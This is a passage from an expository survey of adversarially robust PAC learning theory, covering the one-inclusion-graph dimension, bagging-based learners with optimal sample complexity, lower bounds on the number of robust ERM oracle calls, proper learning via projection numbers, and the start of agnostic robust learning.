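Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) object in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* that the dimension relies on a graph that may have infinitely many vertices and edges, and note that a simpler characterization has yet to be found. They study a relaxed version of the problem, in which the learner competes only with hypotheses that withstand slightly larger perturbations than the adversary can make.

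The definition uses only finite subgraphs, so the graph's infinite size is not in itself a problem there. It matters more for the learner in the upper bound, which needs an orientation of the whole graph, and Rado's principle does not construct one. The lack of a simpler characterization is a more serious gap, because there is no general method for calculating 𝔇_U(H) for a new class and adversary. The exact values above all come from special structure, such as a graph without edges or an orientation that is easy to find.

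Ashtiani and colleagues also criticize the standard framework for fixing one perturbation map, which a learner cannot realistically know. The dimension's value can change with the map. For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, it is 3 if the adversary cannot move any point and 1 if the adversary can move every point anywhere.

As a simpler candidate, Montasser and colleagues proposed the full-degree dimension, which involves no orientations.

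## How VC dimension bounds the robust sample complexity

𝔇_U(H) is hard to calculate for a particular adversary, but the VC dimension d gives a bound on the sample complexity that holds for every perturbation map. Montasser and colleagues proved the first such bound in 2019, and it can be exponential in d. Two proofs from 2026 reduce the bound to the order of d/ε at a fixed confidence level, the same as in ordinary PAC learning. Both proofs analyse learners that run RERM on many parts of the training sample and take a majority vote.

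### The 2019 learner

The boosting method behind the sample bound for 𝔇_U(H) needs a weak learner with robust risk below 1/3. RERM has no such guarantee, even for classes of VC dimension 1, but it has a weaker guarantee about individual points. By classical PAC theory, for any weights on a finite set of perturbed training points, we can select on the order of d of the points so that every hypothesis in H that is correct on them has weighted error below 1/3. Each selected point is a perturbation of some training example, so running RERM on those training examples gives a hypothesis that is correct on all the selected points and so has weighted error below 1/3.

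The 2019 learner uses this fact in four steps:

1. Run RERM on every set of n training examples, where n is of order d, and keep the resulting hypotheses as candidates.
2. Give each perturbation of a training example the label of that example. Put two of these labelled points in the same group if exactly the same candidates are correct on both, and keep one point from each group.
3. Run a boosting algorithm on the remaining points. In each round, it picks a candidate whose weighted error is below 1/3.
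4. Draw a small number of the boosted hypotheses at random and output their majority vote.

The second step is needed because boosting requires a finite set of points, and the perturbation sets may be infinite. With m training examples, the number of groups is at most (e²m/d)^(d·d*), where d* is the dual VC dimension of H. Boosting then takes on the order of d·d*·log(m/d) rounds, after which each perturbed training point is labeled correctly by at least 5/9 of the chosen hypotheses.

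The fourth step shortens this list. We can choose on the order of d* hypotheses from it so that the proportion that is correct changes by less than 1/18 at every point. At every point, more than half of the chosen hypotheses are therefore still correct, so their majority vote makes no robust errors on the training sample.

Each of these d* hypotheses comes from about d training examples, so an ordered list of order d·d* examples determines the vote. The compression argument from the previous section then shows that the learner needs at most on the order of

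(d·d*/ε) · log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

examples.

### Why this bound can be exponential

The dual VC dimension d* is the largest k for which H contains k hypotheses such that, for each of the 2^k ways to assign labels to these hypotheses, some instance receives exactly those labels from them.

For example, let H consist of three hypotheses on eight instances, with one instance for each of the eight patterns of labels. The three hypotheses satisfy the condition, so d* = 3, but the VC dimension is only 1 because shattering two instances would take four hypotheses. More generally, 2^(d+1) − 1 hypotheses with an instance for every pattern have VC dimension d and dual VC dimension 2^(d+1) − 1. Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that this is the largest possible d* for a class of VC dimension d.

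For d = 10, the product d·d* can therefore reach 20,470. The product is much smaller for many natural classes. Halfspaces, for example, have dual VC dimension of order d, so the 2019 bound is of order d²/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

Montasser and colleagues could prove only that the 2022 dimension 𝔇_U(H) is at most of order d·d*, the same product as before, up to logarithmic factors, for every perturbation map U. They conjectured that the factor d* can be dropped, giving 𝔇_U(H) ≤ O(d) for every U. The constant in this bound must be at least 3, since thresholds have d = 1 and 𝔇_U(H) = 3 when the adversary moves points by up to 0.1.

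### A vote over all subsets

Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 as a way to stabilize predictors. It trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and combines the results by averaging or voting. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a version that they call binomial bagging, in which each resample keeps each training example with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Their idealized learner considers all possible resamples:

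1. For each of the 2^m subsets A of the m training examples, run RERM on A and call the result h_A.
2. For each input z, predict +1 if at least half of the hypotheses h_A assign +1 to z, and −1 otherwise.

The same RERM rule handles every subset, including the empty one, and its output does not depend on the order of the examples.

Suppose the hypotheses are thresholds, the adversary can move points by up to 0.1, and the training examples are (0.2, −1) and (0.8, +1). Suppose also that RERM chooses the midpoint of the range of thresholds between 0 and 1 that make no robust errors.

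| Subset | Thresholds without robust errors | RERM's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, −1) | above 0.3 | 0.65 |
| (0.8, +1) | up to 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Both | above 0.3, up to 0.7 | 0.5 |

The vote assigns +1 to z when at least two of the four thresholds are at or below z, so the result is the threshold 0.5.

Voting helps little here, but it matters for the class that no proper learner can learn robustly. In the version of that class for a single sample size, no two hypotheses err at the same point. A hypothesis returned by RERM may make a robust error on many unseen examples, but the vote is wrong at a point where that hypothesis errs only if RERM returns the same hypothesis for at least half of all subsets. None of those subsets can contain an example on which the hypothesis makes a robust error.

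### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri use this observation to prove a bound for every class of VC dimension d ≥ 1 and every perturbation map. Given any robustly realizable sample of m examples, they leave out each example in turn, train the vote on the other m − 1, and check whether it makes a robust error on the one left out. By their lemma, this happens for at most 60d examples, however large m is.

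Let q be the number of examples (x_i, y_i) for which the vote trained without that example mislabels some point of U(x_i). For each of these examples, let z_i be one such point. The rest of the proof uses only these q points and depends on which of them each of the 2^m hypotheses h_A mislabels.

Half of the 2^m subsets omit example i, and their hypotheses are exactly the ones that vote when example i is left out. This vote is wrong at z_i, so at least half of those hypotheses, and therefore at least a quarter of all 2^m, mislabel z_i.

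This holds for each of the q points, so a hypothesis h_A mislabels at least q/4 of them on average over all subsets A. Let p be the proportion of subsets whose hypothesis mislabels at least q/5 of the points. These hypotheses mislabel at most q points each, and the others fewer than q/5, so

q/4 ≤ p · q + (1 − p) · q/5.

Solving for p gives p ≥ 1/16. At least 2^m/16 subsets therefore produce a hypothesis with at least q/5 errors.

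**The errors form few patterns.** Record for each hypothesis in H which of the q points it mislabels. Since the correct labels are fixed, the error pattern determines the labels the hypothesis gives to z_1, …, z_q, and vice versa. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, H produces at most (eq/d)^d patterns when q ≥ d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least

2^m / (16 · (eq/d)^d)

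different subsets.

**A pattern with many errors comes from few subsets.** Because the sample is robustly realizable, RERM makes no robust errors on A. If A contains example i, then h_A is correct on all of U(x_i), so if h_A mislabels z_i, A omits example i. Every subset that produces a given pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore omits all the examples where those errors occur, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets.

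Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d,

or, after taking logarithms to base 2,

q/5 ≤ 4 + d · log₂(eq/d).

At q = 60d, the left side is 12d and the right side is less than 4 + 7.4d, which is less than 12d for every d ≥ 1. For larger q the left side grows faster, so q must be below 60d, which proves the lemma.

The last inequality can also be understood in terms of information. Choosing a random subset takes one coin flip per example, and an error on an example reveals that the subset omits it. A pattern with q/5 errors thus reveals the outcomes of q/5 flips, or q/5 bits. But a class of VC dimension d has so few patterns that specifying one takes only about d · log₂(eq/d) bits, so q cannot be much larger than d.

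The proof uses the VC dimension of the hypothesis class rather than that of the robust-loss class, which can be infinite even when d = 1. A hypothesis makes a robust error on (x_i, y_i) if it errs at any point of U(x_i), and different hypotheses may err at different points. Because the vote is a single predictor, we can fix one point z_i in U(x_i) where it errs and check which hypotheses also err there. The argument then depends only on how hypotheses label q fixed points, and the ordinary VC dimension bounds the number of ways they can do so.

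The constant 60 is not tight. For d = 1 there are at most q + 1 patterns, and the same comparison excludes q ≥ 49.

By exchangeability, the lemma bounds the expected robust risk of the vote with n training examples by 60d/(n + 1).

### Montasser's proof with bootstrap samples

Montasser obtained the same rate slightly earlier, in August 2026. His learner uses Breiman's original resampling, where each bootstrap sample is n draws with replacement from the n training examples. The idealized version takes a vote over the RERM hypotheses from all nⁿ possible sequences of draws.

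The proof starts from the order in which the adversary and the learner act. An adversary facing a single RERM hypothesis can choose a perturbation that suits that hypothesis, and the expected robust risk may then stay above a positive constant however many examples the learner has. An adversary facing a vote needs one perturbation that many of the hypotheses mislabel. Montasser therefore studies the quantity

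a(x, y) = the supremum, over z in U(x), of the probability that a RERM hypothesis trained on n random examples mislabels z.

In this quantity, the supremum over perturbations is outside the probability over training samples, whereas in the expected robust risk of a single RERM hypothesis it is inside.

This exchange reduces the problem to ordinary learning. For each instance x, let φ(x) be a perturbation in U(x) at which the probability of a mistake is as large as possible, or arbitrarily close to it. The choice depends on the distribution and the RERM rule, but not on the training sample. A hypothesis now counts as wrong on (x, y) if it mislabels φ(x). Since φ is a fixed function, the sets of examples that hypotheses get wrong in this sense have VC dimension at most d. A RERM hypothesis is never wrong on its own training examples, because φ(x) belongs to U(x). Results about ordinary hypotheses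 that fit their training data therefore apply.

The classical result of this kind would bound the average of a(x, y) by order (d/n) · log(n/d). Montasser removes the logarithm with a recent theorem by Rawal, Zhivotovskiy and others, which bounds the average of the square:

average of a(x, y)² ≤ c · d/n,

where c is a universal constant. Squaring reduces the contribution of examples with a small probability of a mistake. Such examples can produce the logarithm in the risk of a single hypothesis, but they hardly affect a vote, which fails only where many hypotheses are wrong. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a random example has a(x, y) ≥ θ is at most c · d/(θ²n).

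Montasser applies this to the uniform distribution on a fixed, robustly realizable sample of n examples to obtain a leave-one-out bound. A sequence of n − 1 draws misses example i with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e. Conditional on missing example i, the sequence is a bootstrap sample of the other n − 1 examples.

Suppose the vote trained without example i mislabels a point z in U(x_i). Then at least half of the bootstrap samples that miss example i give a hypothesis that mislabels z. These samples make up at least 1/(2e) of all sequences of draws, so a(x_i, y_i) ≥ 1/(2e). The bound with θ = 1/(2e) limits the number of such examples to a constant times d.

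Both proofs use the fact that RERM can make a robust error only on an example missing from its resample, but they differ in how they bound the number of examples on which the vote errs. Montasser's argument uses the second-moment theorem and leaves the constant unspecified, while Hanneke and Shaeiri need only the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma and obtain the constant 60.

Both papers are preprints. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that they proved their results independently, before Montasser's preprint became public. Montasser discloses using ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs, and for some of the writing. The counting proof gives the same linear bound without relying on the lemmas in Montasser's paper, and it is short enough to check by hand.

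### From an average to a high-probability guarantee

The leave-one-out bound controls only the average risk, and splitting the sample to obtain a high-probability guarantee would multiply d by log(1/δ).

Both 2026 papers instead use a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2023. The learner trains a bagged vote f_t on the first t examples, for every t from m/4 to m − 1, and outputs the majority vote of all these predictors. (For simplicity, let m be divisible by 4.) The analysis tests each f_t on example t + 1, which played no part in its training, and considers these tests in two directions:

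- **Forwards.** Given the first t examples, the probability that f_t fails its test is exactly its robust risk. The total number of failed tests is therefore close to the sum of the robust risks of all the predictors.
- **Backwards.** Suppose we know which examples are the first t + 1, but not their order. Each of them is equally likely to come last and serve as the test. At most 60d of them would make f_t fail, so it fails with probability at most 60d/(t + 1).

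Summing 60d/(t + 1) from t = m/4 to m − 1 gives at most 60d · ln 4, or about 83d, which does not grow with m. The leave-one-out bound holds for every robustly realizable sample, so the backward estimate holds at each step, whatever the later examples are. Standard concentration inequalities for such sequences then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of failed tests and the sum of the robust risks are both O(d + log(1/δ)).

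There are 3m/4 predictors, so their average robust risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. If the final vote makes a robust error on an example, at least half of the predictors are wrong at some common perturbation. Its robust risk is therefore at most twice the average. Solving for m shows that robust learning needs at most on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the realizable setting.

The constants are large. With the 60d bound and the simplest version of the concentration argument, the guarantee is a robust risk of about 900d/m + 11 ln(2/δ)/m, which is informative only when m is more than about 900d. The result establishes how the sample complexity grows, but it isn't a practical estimate of how much data a particular model needs.

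### Why no uniform bound can be smaller

A uniform bound must also hold for the map U(x) = {x}, which reduces robust learning to ordinary PAC learning. Ordinary PAC learning requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples for every nontrivial class, so the new bound is optimal up to a constant. In this worst-case sense, robustness requires no additional examples beyond a constant factor.

With this map, RERM is the same as ERM, so the counting argument also gives a short proof that ordinary PAC learning can achieve the optimal rate.

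The uniform bound also improves results for restricted adversaries. If every U(x) has at most k points, the earlier bounds were of order d · log(k)/ε, up to further logarithms, and the new bound removes the factor log k. Montasser notes a similar gain for the relaxed problem with tolerance that Ashtiani and colleagues studied. For balls in p dimensions, the best earlier bound grew with p and with the logarithm of the inverse tolerance. The new bound depends on neither and holds without tolerance.

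### When a proper learner is enough

Bagging outputs a vote, which need not belong to H, and for some classes no proper learner, meaning one that always outputs a member of H, can succeed. Hanneke and Shaeiri also identify classes for which a proper learner succeeds under every perturbation map. Their condition uses the projection number of H. This is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of hypotheses in H, repetitions allowed, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. If no such k exists, the projection number is infinite.

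Thresholds have projection number 2 because the majority vote of any collection of thresholds is itself a threshold, as in the table above.

If the projection number k is finite, the learner can replace the vote over subsets with a member of H that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the voters dissent. Suppose this member, trained without example i, mislabels a point z_i in U(x_i). Then at least a fraction 1/k of the hypotheses trained without example i also mislabel z_i, since otherwise the member would have agreed with their correct majority. The counting proof still works with 1/k in place of 1/2, and it bounds the leave-one-out errors by order k · d · log k.

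The learner cannot vote over prefixes, because that might produce a predictor outside H. It instead picks on the order of log(1/δ) of the prefix hypotheses at random and keeps the one with the fewest robust errors on examples set aside for this purpose. This takes at most on the order of

(k · d · log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in total. Even for ordinary proper learning, the best earlier bound of this type had k² in place of k and also multiplied log(1/δ) by k².

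The class that defeats proper learners must therefore have an infinite projection number, since its VC dimension is at most 1.

### The dimension is at most 180d

Montasser states that his leave-one-out lemma settles the 2022 conjecture that 𝔇_U(H) ≤ O(d). Hanneke and Shaeiri's lemma gives an explicit constant. The bound of 180d below is derived from their published lemma, but they do not state it as a theorem.

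An edge labelled z in the global one-inclusion graph joins two datasets of size n that share n − 1 examples and differ in one, which is (x, +1) in one dataset and (x̃, −1) in the other. To direct the edge, we train the bagged vote on the shared examples and use it to predict the label of z. If it predicts +1, the edge points towards the dataset with (x, +1). Otherwise, it points towards the dataset with (x̃, −1). The direction depends only on z and the shared examples, which are the same at both ends, so each edge gets exactly one direction.

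If an example (x, y) in a dataset v has an outgoing edge labelled z, then the vote trained on the other n − 1 examples of v mislabels z. Since z belongs to U(x), this is a leave-one-out robust error on (x, y). The adversarial out-degree of v is therefore at most the number of leave-one-out robust errors, which is at most 60d.

If n is greater than 180d, every out-degree under this orientation is below n/3, so no finite subgraph has the property that defines 𝔇_U(H). Hence

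𝔇_U(H) ≤ 180d

for every perturbation map U.

The leave-one-out bound for the vote holds for each dataset, so the vote's predictions can direct the edges without the averaging that a general learner requires. The general conversion from the previous section uses only expected risk and would give a bound of 1,440d.

For the map U(x) = {x}, the 2022 dimension 𝔇_U(H) is at least d. Its largest value over all perturbation maps therefore lies between d and 180d, so it equals the VC dimension up to a constant factor.

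Combined with the 2022 upper bound, the conjecture gives a sample complexity bound on the order of (d/ε) · log²(d/ε) at a fixed confidence level, which is not optimal. The direct analysis of bagging avoids the squared logarithm.

### Bagging against a fixed adversary

Bagging can need far fewer examples than the uniform bound. Let X have d points, let H contain all functions on X, and let U(x) = X for every x. The VC dimension is d, but RERM returns the correct constant hypothesis for every nonempty subset of a robustly realizable sample. With two training examples, at least three of the four voting hypotheses are therefore correct everywhere, and the vote has robust risk zero.

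In other cases bagging cannot adapt to the adversary. It is a local learner, provided that RERM does not use the rest of the perturbation map to choose between equally good hypotheses. A finite version of the class on which local learners fail shows how much this can worsen its performance.

If we keep only the first d blocks of that construction, the hypotheses differ only on the d middle points. They label these points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is d. As before, a learner given the whole map needs no examples.

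If the distribution is uniform over the 2d positive and negative instances, then by the earlier lower bound, every local learner given at most d/3 examples has an expected robust risk of at least 1/6 for some perturbation map. With d = 300, for example, bagging on 100 examples has an expected robust risk of at least 1/6 for such a map, while the global learner has zero robust risk without any data.

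## What the optimal learners cost to run

Sample complexity does not measure how much computation a learner performs on its examples. For robust learners, the usual measure is the number of calls to an RERM oracle, a black box that takes a labelled dataset and returns a hypothesis.

This measure leaves out the computation each call requires. Finding a hypothesis that is correct on every perturbation of every training example can be hard. Montasser regards adversarial training as a heuristic for RERM. Such a heuristic may return a hypothesis with robust errors even when the class contains one without any, and the guarantees for bagging do not cover that case.

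### Three learners compared

The global-graph learner is best understood as an existence result. It requires an optimal orientation of a possibly infinite graph, and the proofs do not construct one. Even a small finite problem produces a huge graph. For thresholds on 100 points, the graph on datasets of size 20 has more than 5 × 10²⁰ vertices, because any 20 of the points, all labeled +1, form a vertex.

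The 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues is an explicit algorithm, but it requires a great deal of computation. It calls RERM on every set of n training examples, where n is of order d. With 1,000 training examples and n = 10, this takes about 2.6 × 10²³ calls. The learner must then sort the perturbed training points into groups and run boosting on them. For intervals, which have d = d* = 2, the bound on the number of groups is about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ with 1,000 examples. The RERM calls could run in parallel, but the boosting rounds could not, because the weights in each round depend on the hypotheses chosen earlier.

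The practical version of bagging takes a vote over a few random resamples instead of all of them. Montasser proved that on the order of d* + log(1/δ) RERM calls are enough, and they can all run in parallel.

| Learner | Examples needed at fixed confidence | RERM calls with m examples | Parallel? | Knowledge of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-graph learner | Within a constant factor of the best possible for each H and U, for expected risk | Not based on RERM; needs an optimal orientation | No algorithm known in general | The whole map |
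| 2019 learner | Order (d·d*/ε) · log(d·d*/ε) | m^O(d) | RERM calls yes, boosting rounds no | Perturbation sets of the training points |
| Bagging | Order d/ε | O(d* + log(1/δ)) | Yes | Perturbation sets of the training points, used only inside RERM |

Bagging uses U only inside RERM, so it also works when the learner has no description of U but can carry out RERM some other way. The learner could, for example, use a perfect attack oracle, which takes a predictor and a labelled example and either finds a perturbation that the predictor mislabels or confirms that none exists. Montasser notes that with this oracle, bagging reduces the number of attacks needed from exponential to polynomial in d and d*, multiplied in both cases by the Littlestone dimension of H.

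### Why about d* votes are enough

Montasser's practical learner builds each voter in three steps:

1. Choose t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on the result.

The idealized learner would take a probability-weighted vote over all possible outcomes of this procedure. The practical learner runs the procedure N times and takes the majority vote of the N resulting hypotheses.

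At any single point z, the share of the N sampled hypotheses that mislabel z is likely to be close to the share in the full vote, and the N needed for a given accuracy does not depend on how many hypotheses the full vote contains. But the adversary chooses z after the learner has drawn the sample, and could pick a point where the two shares differ widely. The sample must therefore be accurate at every point simultaneously.

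Uniform convergence provides this if we exchange the roles of points and hypotheses. Each point z defines a function on hypotheses, which maps h to the label h(z). These functions form the dual class, whose VC dimension is d*. The randomly drawn hypotheses now play the part of training examples. By the classical theorem, on the order of

(d* + log(1/δ)) / τ²

random hypotheses are enough for the poll to be within τ of the full vote at every point, with probability at least 1 − δ. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff introduced this technique in 2016 to shorten compression schemes, and the last step of the 2019 learner also uses it.

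For thresholds, the share of voters that assign +1 to z is the share of thresholds at or below z. As a function of z, this share is a distribution function, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of estimating it from a random sample. With 170 random thresholds, the estimate is within 1/8 of the true share at every z simultaneously with probability at least 99%, regardless of the number of training examples.

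If only 51% of the full vote is correct at z, the sampled vote can still be wrong there. Montasser therefore proves the stronger property that, on most examples, fewer than a quarter of all the voters are wrong at every perturbation. If the sample is accurate to within 1/8, fewer than 3/8 of the sampled voters are wrong at each perturbation, so the sampled vote is correct. The leave-one-out proof needs only a larger constant to count examples on which at least a quarter of the voters are wrong, instead of half.

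Hanneke and Shaeiri apply the same argument to their version of bagging, but they approximate a separate vote for each of about 3m/4 prefixes of the training sample, and each vote takes on the order of d* + log(m/δ) calls. Montasser's learner avoids the extra factor of m by choosing a new random prefix for each voter.

The number of calls is therefore modest for halfspaces and neural networks with threshold activations, where d* is at most polynomial in d. But when d* is exponential in d, a class with d = 10 may need thousands of calls.

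### A lower bound on RERM calls

Montasser also proved that this exponential number of calls is sometimes unavoidable. For every d and every sample size m, there are a perturbation map U and a finite family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which any learner that makes at most d* − 1 RERM calls can fail. For some class in the family and some robustly realizable distribution, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

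The learner may be randomized and improper, may know U and the whole family, and may choose each call based on earlier answers. But it does not know which class in the family it must learn, and it can access that class only through RERM. A learner that knew the class could work out RERM's answers without calling it.

The construction starts with K hypotheses h_1, …, h_K. Let B = 2^d − 1, so that d* = 2B + 1. Each point has a type (b, J), where b is a label and J is a set of at most B hypotheses. The hypotheses in J give the point the label −b, and all others give it the label b.

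These types give the class the required dimensions. At any point, at most B hypotheses can disagree with b, so no point splits 2B + 2 hypotheses evenly. Shattering d + 1 points would require 2^(d+1) = 2B + 2 hypotheses that split evenly at each point, so the VC dimension is at most d. A d* above 2B + 1 would also require a point that splits 2B + 2 hypotheses evenly, so d* is at most 2B + 1. It reaches 2B + 1 because, for each way of labeling 2B + 1 hypotheses, one of the two labels goes to at most B of them, and so some point gives them those labels.

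The points form many separate blocks, each containing one point of every type. In each block, a random assignment determines which point has which type. Different assignments give the different classes in the family.

The target is a hypothesis h_t, chosen at random and hidden from the learner. Each example is generated by drawing a block, a label Y and a random set A of hypotheses that excludes the target. Each other hypothesis belongs to A with probability 1 − 1/(1000d*). The adversary can present any point in the block whose type is (Y, J) with J contained in A.

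A hypothesis makes a robust error on this example exactly when it belongs to A. If h_i is in A, the adversary can present the point of type (Y, {i}), which h_i labels −Y. Otherwise, h_i labels every point the adversary can present as Y. The target therefore has robust risk zero, while every other hypothesis errs on almost every example.

More examples rule out more hypotheses, but Montasser chooses K after fixing m so that about 1,000d* wrong hypotheses are still expected to remain. For d = 1, this requires 9 million hypotheses when m = 1 and 27 billion when m = 2. The sample does not distinguish the target from the other remaining hypotheses, so d* − 1 calls return it with probability below 1/1000.

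The learner could still combine the returned hypotheses, as bagging does. But it has at most 2B of them, so we can split them into two sets Q₁ and Q₂ with at most B members each. Every block then contains two points that look alike, z⁺ of type (+1, Q₁) and z⁻ of type (−1, Q₂).

For d = 1, we have B = 1 and d* = 3, so the learner can make two calls. Suppose they return h_1 and h_2, with Q₁ = {h_1} and Q₂ = {h_2}:

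| Hypothesis | Label of z⁺ | Label of z⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| h_1, returned | −1 | −1 |
| h_2, returned | +1 | +1 |
| All others, including the target | +1 | −1 |

Each returned hypothesis gives both points the same label, but the target gives them opposite labels. Since A almost always contains all returned hypotheses, the adversary can nearly always present z⁺ when the label is +1 and z⁻ when it is −1.

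There are more than 1,000m blocks, so a test example almost always comes from a block the learner has not seen. Even if the learner can pick out the two points z⁺ and z⁻ in that block, it does not know which is which. Swapping them would not change any label that the learner's returned hypothesis gives.

Suppose the learner has fixed its labels for the two points u and v. There are four equally likely cases, since u may be z⁺ or z⁻ and the true label may be +1 or −1. Across these cases, the adversary presents each point twice, once when the correct label is +1 and once when it is −1, so the learner is wrong in exactly two of the four, whatever labels it chose.

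The oracle could in principle reveal the assignment through how it breaks ties, for example by returning h_7 when a certain block has a certain arrangement. Montasser rules this out by using many blocks. Each answer is one of K hypotheses, so it carries a limited number of bits, and there are enough blocks that the answers give almost no information about an average one. For d = 1 and m = 1, the construction uses about 16 million blocks.

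Together these steps give an expected robust risk above 0.49. If the risk exceeded 1/5 with probability at most 1/3, its expected value would be at most 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/5, or about 0.47. The risk must therefore exceed 1/5 with probability greater than 1/3.

The argument fails once the learner has d* different hypotheses, since 2B + 1 hypotheses cannot be split into two sets of at most B. The majority vote of any 2B + 1 different hypotheses from this class has zero robust risk, because at any point of type (Y, J) at most B of them are wrong and at least B + 1 are right.

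The theorem does not give a single class for which every sample size fails, because K grows with m. It also does not cover classes with a small dual dimension, such as halfspaces.

### Why three votes suffice without an adversary

Ordinary PAC learning needs far fewer ERM calls. Montasser cites a 2023 result by Kasper Green Larsen that bagging reaches the optimal rate with a logarithmic number of calls. Montasser also cites later work that reduced the number to three, with ERM trained on independent samples.

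The second-moment theorem behind Montasser's bagging proof shows why three hypotheses are enough, at least for expected risk. Let a(x) be the probability that ERM trained on n random examples mislabels x. When three hypotheses are trained this way on separate samples, the chance that at least two mislabel x is at most 3a(x)². By the theorem, the average of a(x)² is at most c · d/n, so the majority vote's expected risk is at most 3c · d/n.

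The same calculation works against an adversary for any perturbation fixed in advance. But the adversary can choose the perturbation after seeing the three hypotheses, and it needs only one point where two of them are wrong. In the lower-bound construction, B = 3 when d = 2, so for any three hypotheses and either label Y, every block contains a point of type (Y, J) where J consists of those three. All three are wrong there, and the adversary can nearly always present such a point unless one of them is the target.

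### The cost of a proper output

Predicting with a vote over d* hypotheses also takes more computation, since each one must label every new input. A proper learner avoids this extra computation. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner relies on a finite projection number k_p, which ensures that some member of H matches the majority label on every input where fewer than 1/k_p of the voting hypotheses give a different label.

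Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, introduced the projection number for ordinary learning and calculated it for several classes. For halfspaces in p dimensions, it is p + 2. This follows from a result in convex geometry. If no halfspace fits a finite set of labelled points, then the set contains p + 2 or fewer points that no halfspace fits. In the plane, for example, four points are enough, such as the corners of a square with alternating labels.

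Now take any majority vote of halfspaces and a finite set of points, and suppose that at each point fewer than 1/(p + 2) of the halfspaces disagree with the majority. For any p + 2 of these points, the halfspaces that disagree on at least one of them are less than the whole collection, so at least one halfspace agrees with the majority on all of them. Hence no p + 2 points are in conflict, and a single halfspace fits the majority labels on the whole set.

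The proper robust learner's bound is of order (k_p · d · log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε examples. For halfspaces, d = p + 1, so the bound becomes (p² log p + log(1/δ))/ε, compared with (p + log(1/δ))/ε for the vote. Halfspaces have no such gap in ordinary learning, where Bousquet and colleagues proved that the support vector machine, which picks the separating halfspace with the widest margin, is both proper and optimal.

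The projection number can be infinite even for very simple classes. Suppose the class contains, for each natural number, the hypothesis that assigns +1 to that number and −1 to all others. The majority vote of three or more different hypotheses is −1 everywhere, and the fraction that disagree with it at any point approaches zero as the collection grows. No hypothesis in the class is −1 everywhere, so no finite k satisfies the definition. Adding the function that is −1 everywhere to the class reduces the projection number to 2.

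In ordinary learning, an infinite projection number increases the sample size a proper learner needs by at most a factor of order log(1/ε), because ERM is always a proper learner. In robust learning, proper learners may fail altogether, as they do for the 2019 class that lacks the constant predictor +1. In the version of that class for a single sample size, adding the constant back reduces the projection number to 2.

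Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner starts from the RERM hypotheses of all 2^m subsets, and they do not give a smaller number of calls, but the polling argument also applies here. If the sampled vote is within 1/(2k_p) of the full vote at every point, the learner can project the sampled vote instead. Wherever the projected hypothesis is wrong, at least 1/k_p of the sampled voters are wrong, so at least 1/(2k_p) of the full vote is wrong too. The leave-one-out bound then changes only by a constant factor, and each prefix the learner tests needs on the order of k_p² · (d* + log(1/δ′)) calls, where δ′ is the allowed failure probability for that prefix.

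The projection is a separate computation, in which the learner must find a member of H that matches the majority at every point where few voters dissent. There may be infinitely many such points. For thresholds, the learner can take the median, but a RERM oracle does not provide a general method for this search.

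## Agnostic robust learning

Most of the bounds so far assume that some hypothesis in H has robust risk zero. This assumption fails when the data contain wrong labels, or when the adversary can turn positive and negative instances into the same input. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and compares the learner's robust risk with R*, the smallest robust risk achievable in H.

### From one example to thousands

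Suppose again that H contains all functions and that U(x) = X for every x. One example is enough in the realizable setting, but in the agnostic setting the sample may contain both labels, so the learner must find out which of the two constant predictors is better.

Suppose a fraction 1/2 + γ of the examples have label +1. The constant +1 then has robust risk 1/2 − γ, and the constant −1 has robust risk 1/2 + γ. Choosing the wrong constant gives an excess robust risk of 2γ, so the learner must determine which label is more common whenever 2γ is greater than ε. This is the same problem as deciding from tosses which way a coin is biased.

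Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average of independent draws is to stray far from its expected value. It implies that the majority label among n examples is the wrong one with probability at most e^(−2nγ²). When 2γ = ε, this bound equals δ at n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε². For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 60,000 examples instead of one. No method can improve on the order log(1/δ)/ε², because the number of positive labels varies by about √n from sample to sample, while the bias shifts it by only γn.

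The same difficulty arises for every pair of H and U whose global one-inclusion graph has an edge. An edge means that the adversary can turn the instances of two examples with opposite labels, say (x, +1) and (x̃, −1), into the same z. Any label for z is then wrong for one of the two examples. If the distribution puts probability 1/2 + γ on one example and 1/2 − γ on the other, the learner must again find the direction of a bias. Agnostic learning therefore takes at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples whenever 𝔇_U(H) is at least 1.

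When 𝔇_U(H) = 0, agnostic learning needs no examples. The graph has no edges, so all robustly realizable examples that the adversary could have turned into a given z have the same label. The predictor that assigns this label to each z is robustly correct on every example where some hypothesis in H is, so its robust risk is at most R*.

### The reduction to the realizable setting

For the remaining cases, Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 how to turn a realizable robust learner into an agnostic one, by adapting a method that David, Moran and Yehudayoff had published in 2016 for ordinary learning. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues applied the same reduction to the learner from the global graph. With 𝔇 short for 𝔇_U(H), that learner has expected robust risk of at most 1/3 after 𝔇 examples. Given m training examples, the agnostic learner works as follows:

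1. Run RERM on the whole sample, and discard every example on which the resulting hypothesis makes a robust error. The rest form the largest robustly realizable subsample.
2. Boost the realizable learner on this subsample until the majority vote makes no robust errors on it.
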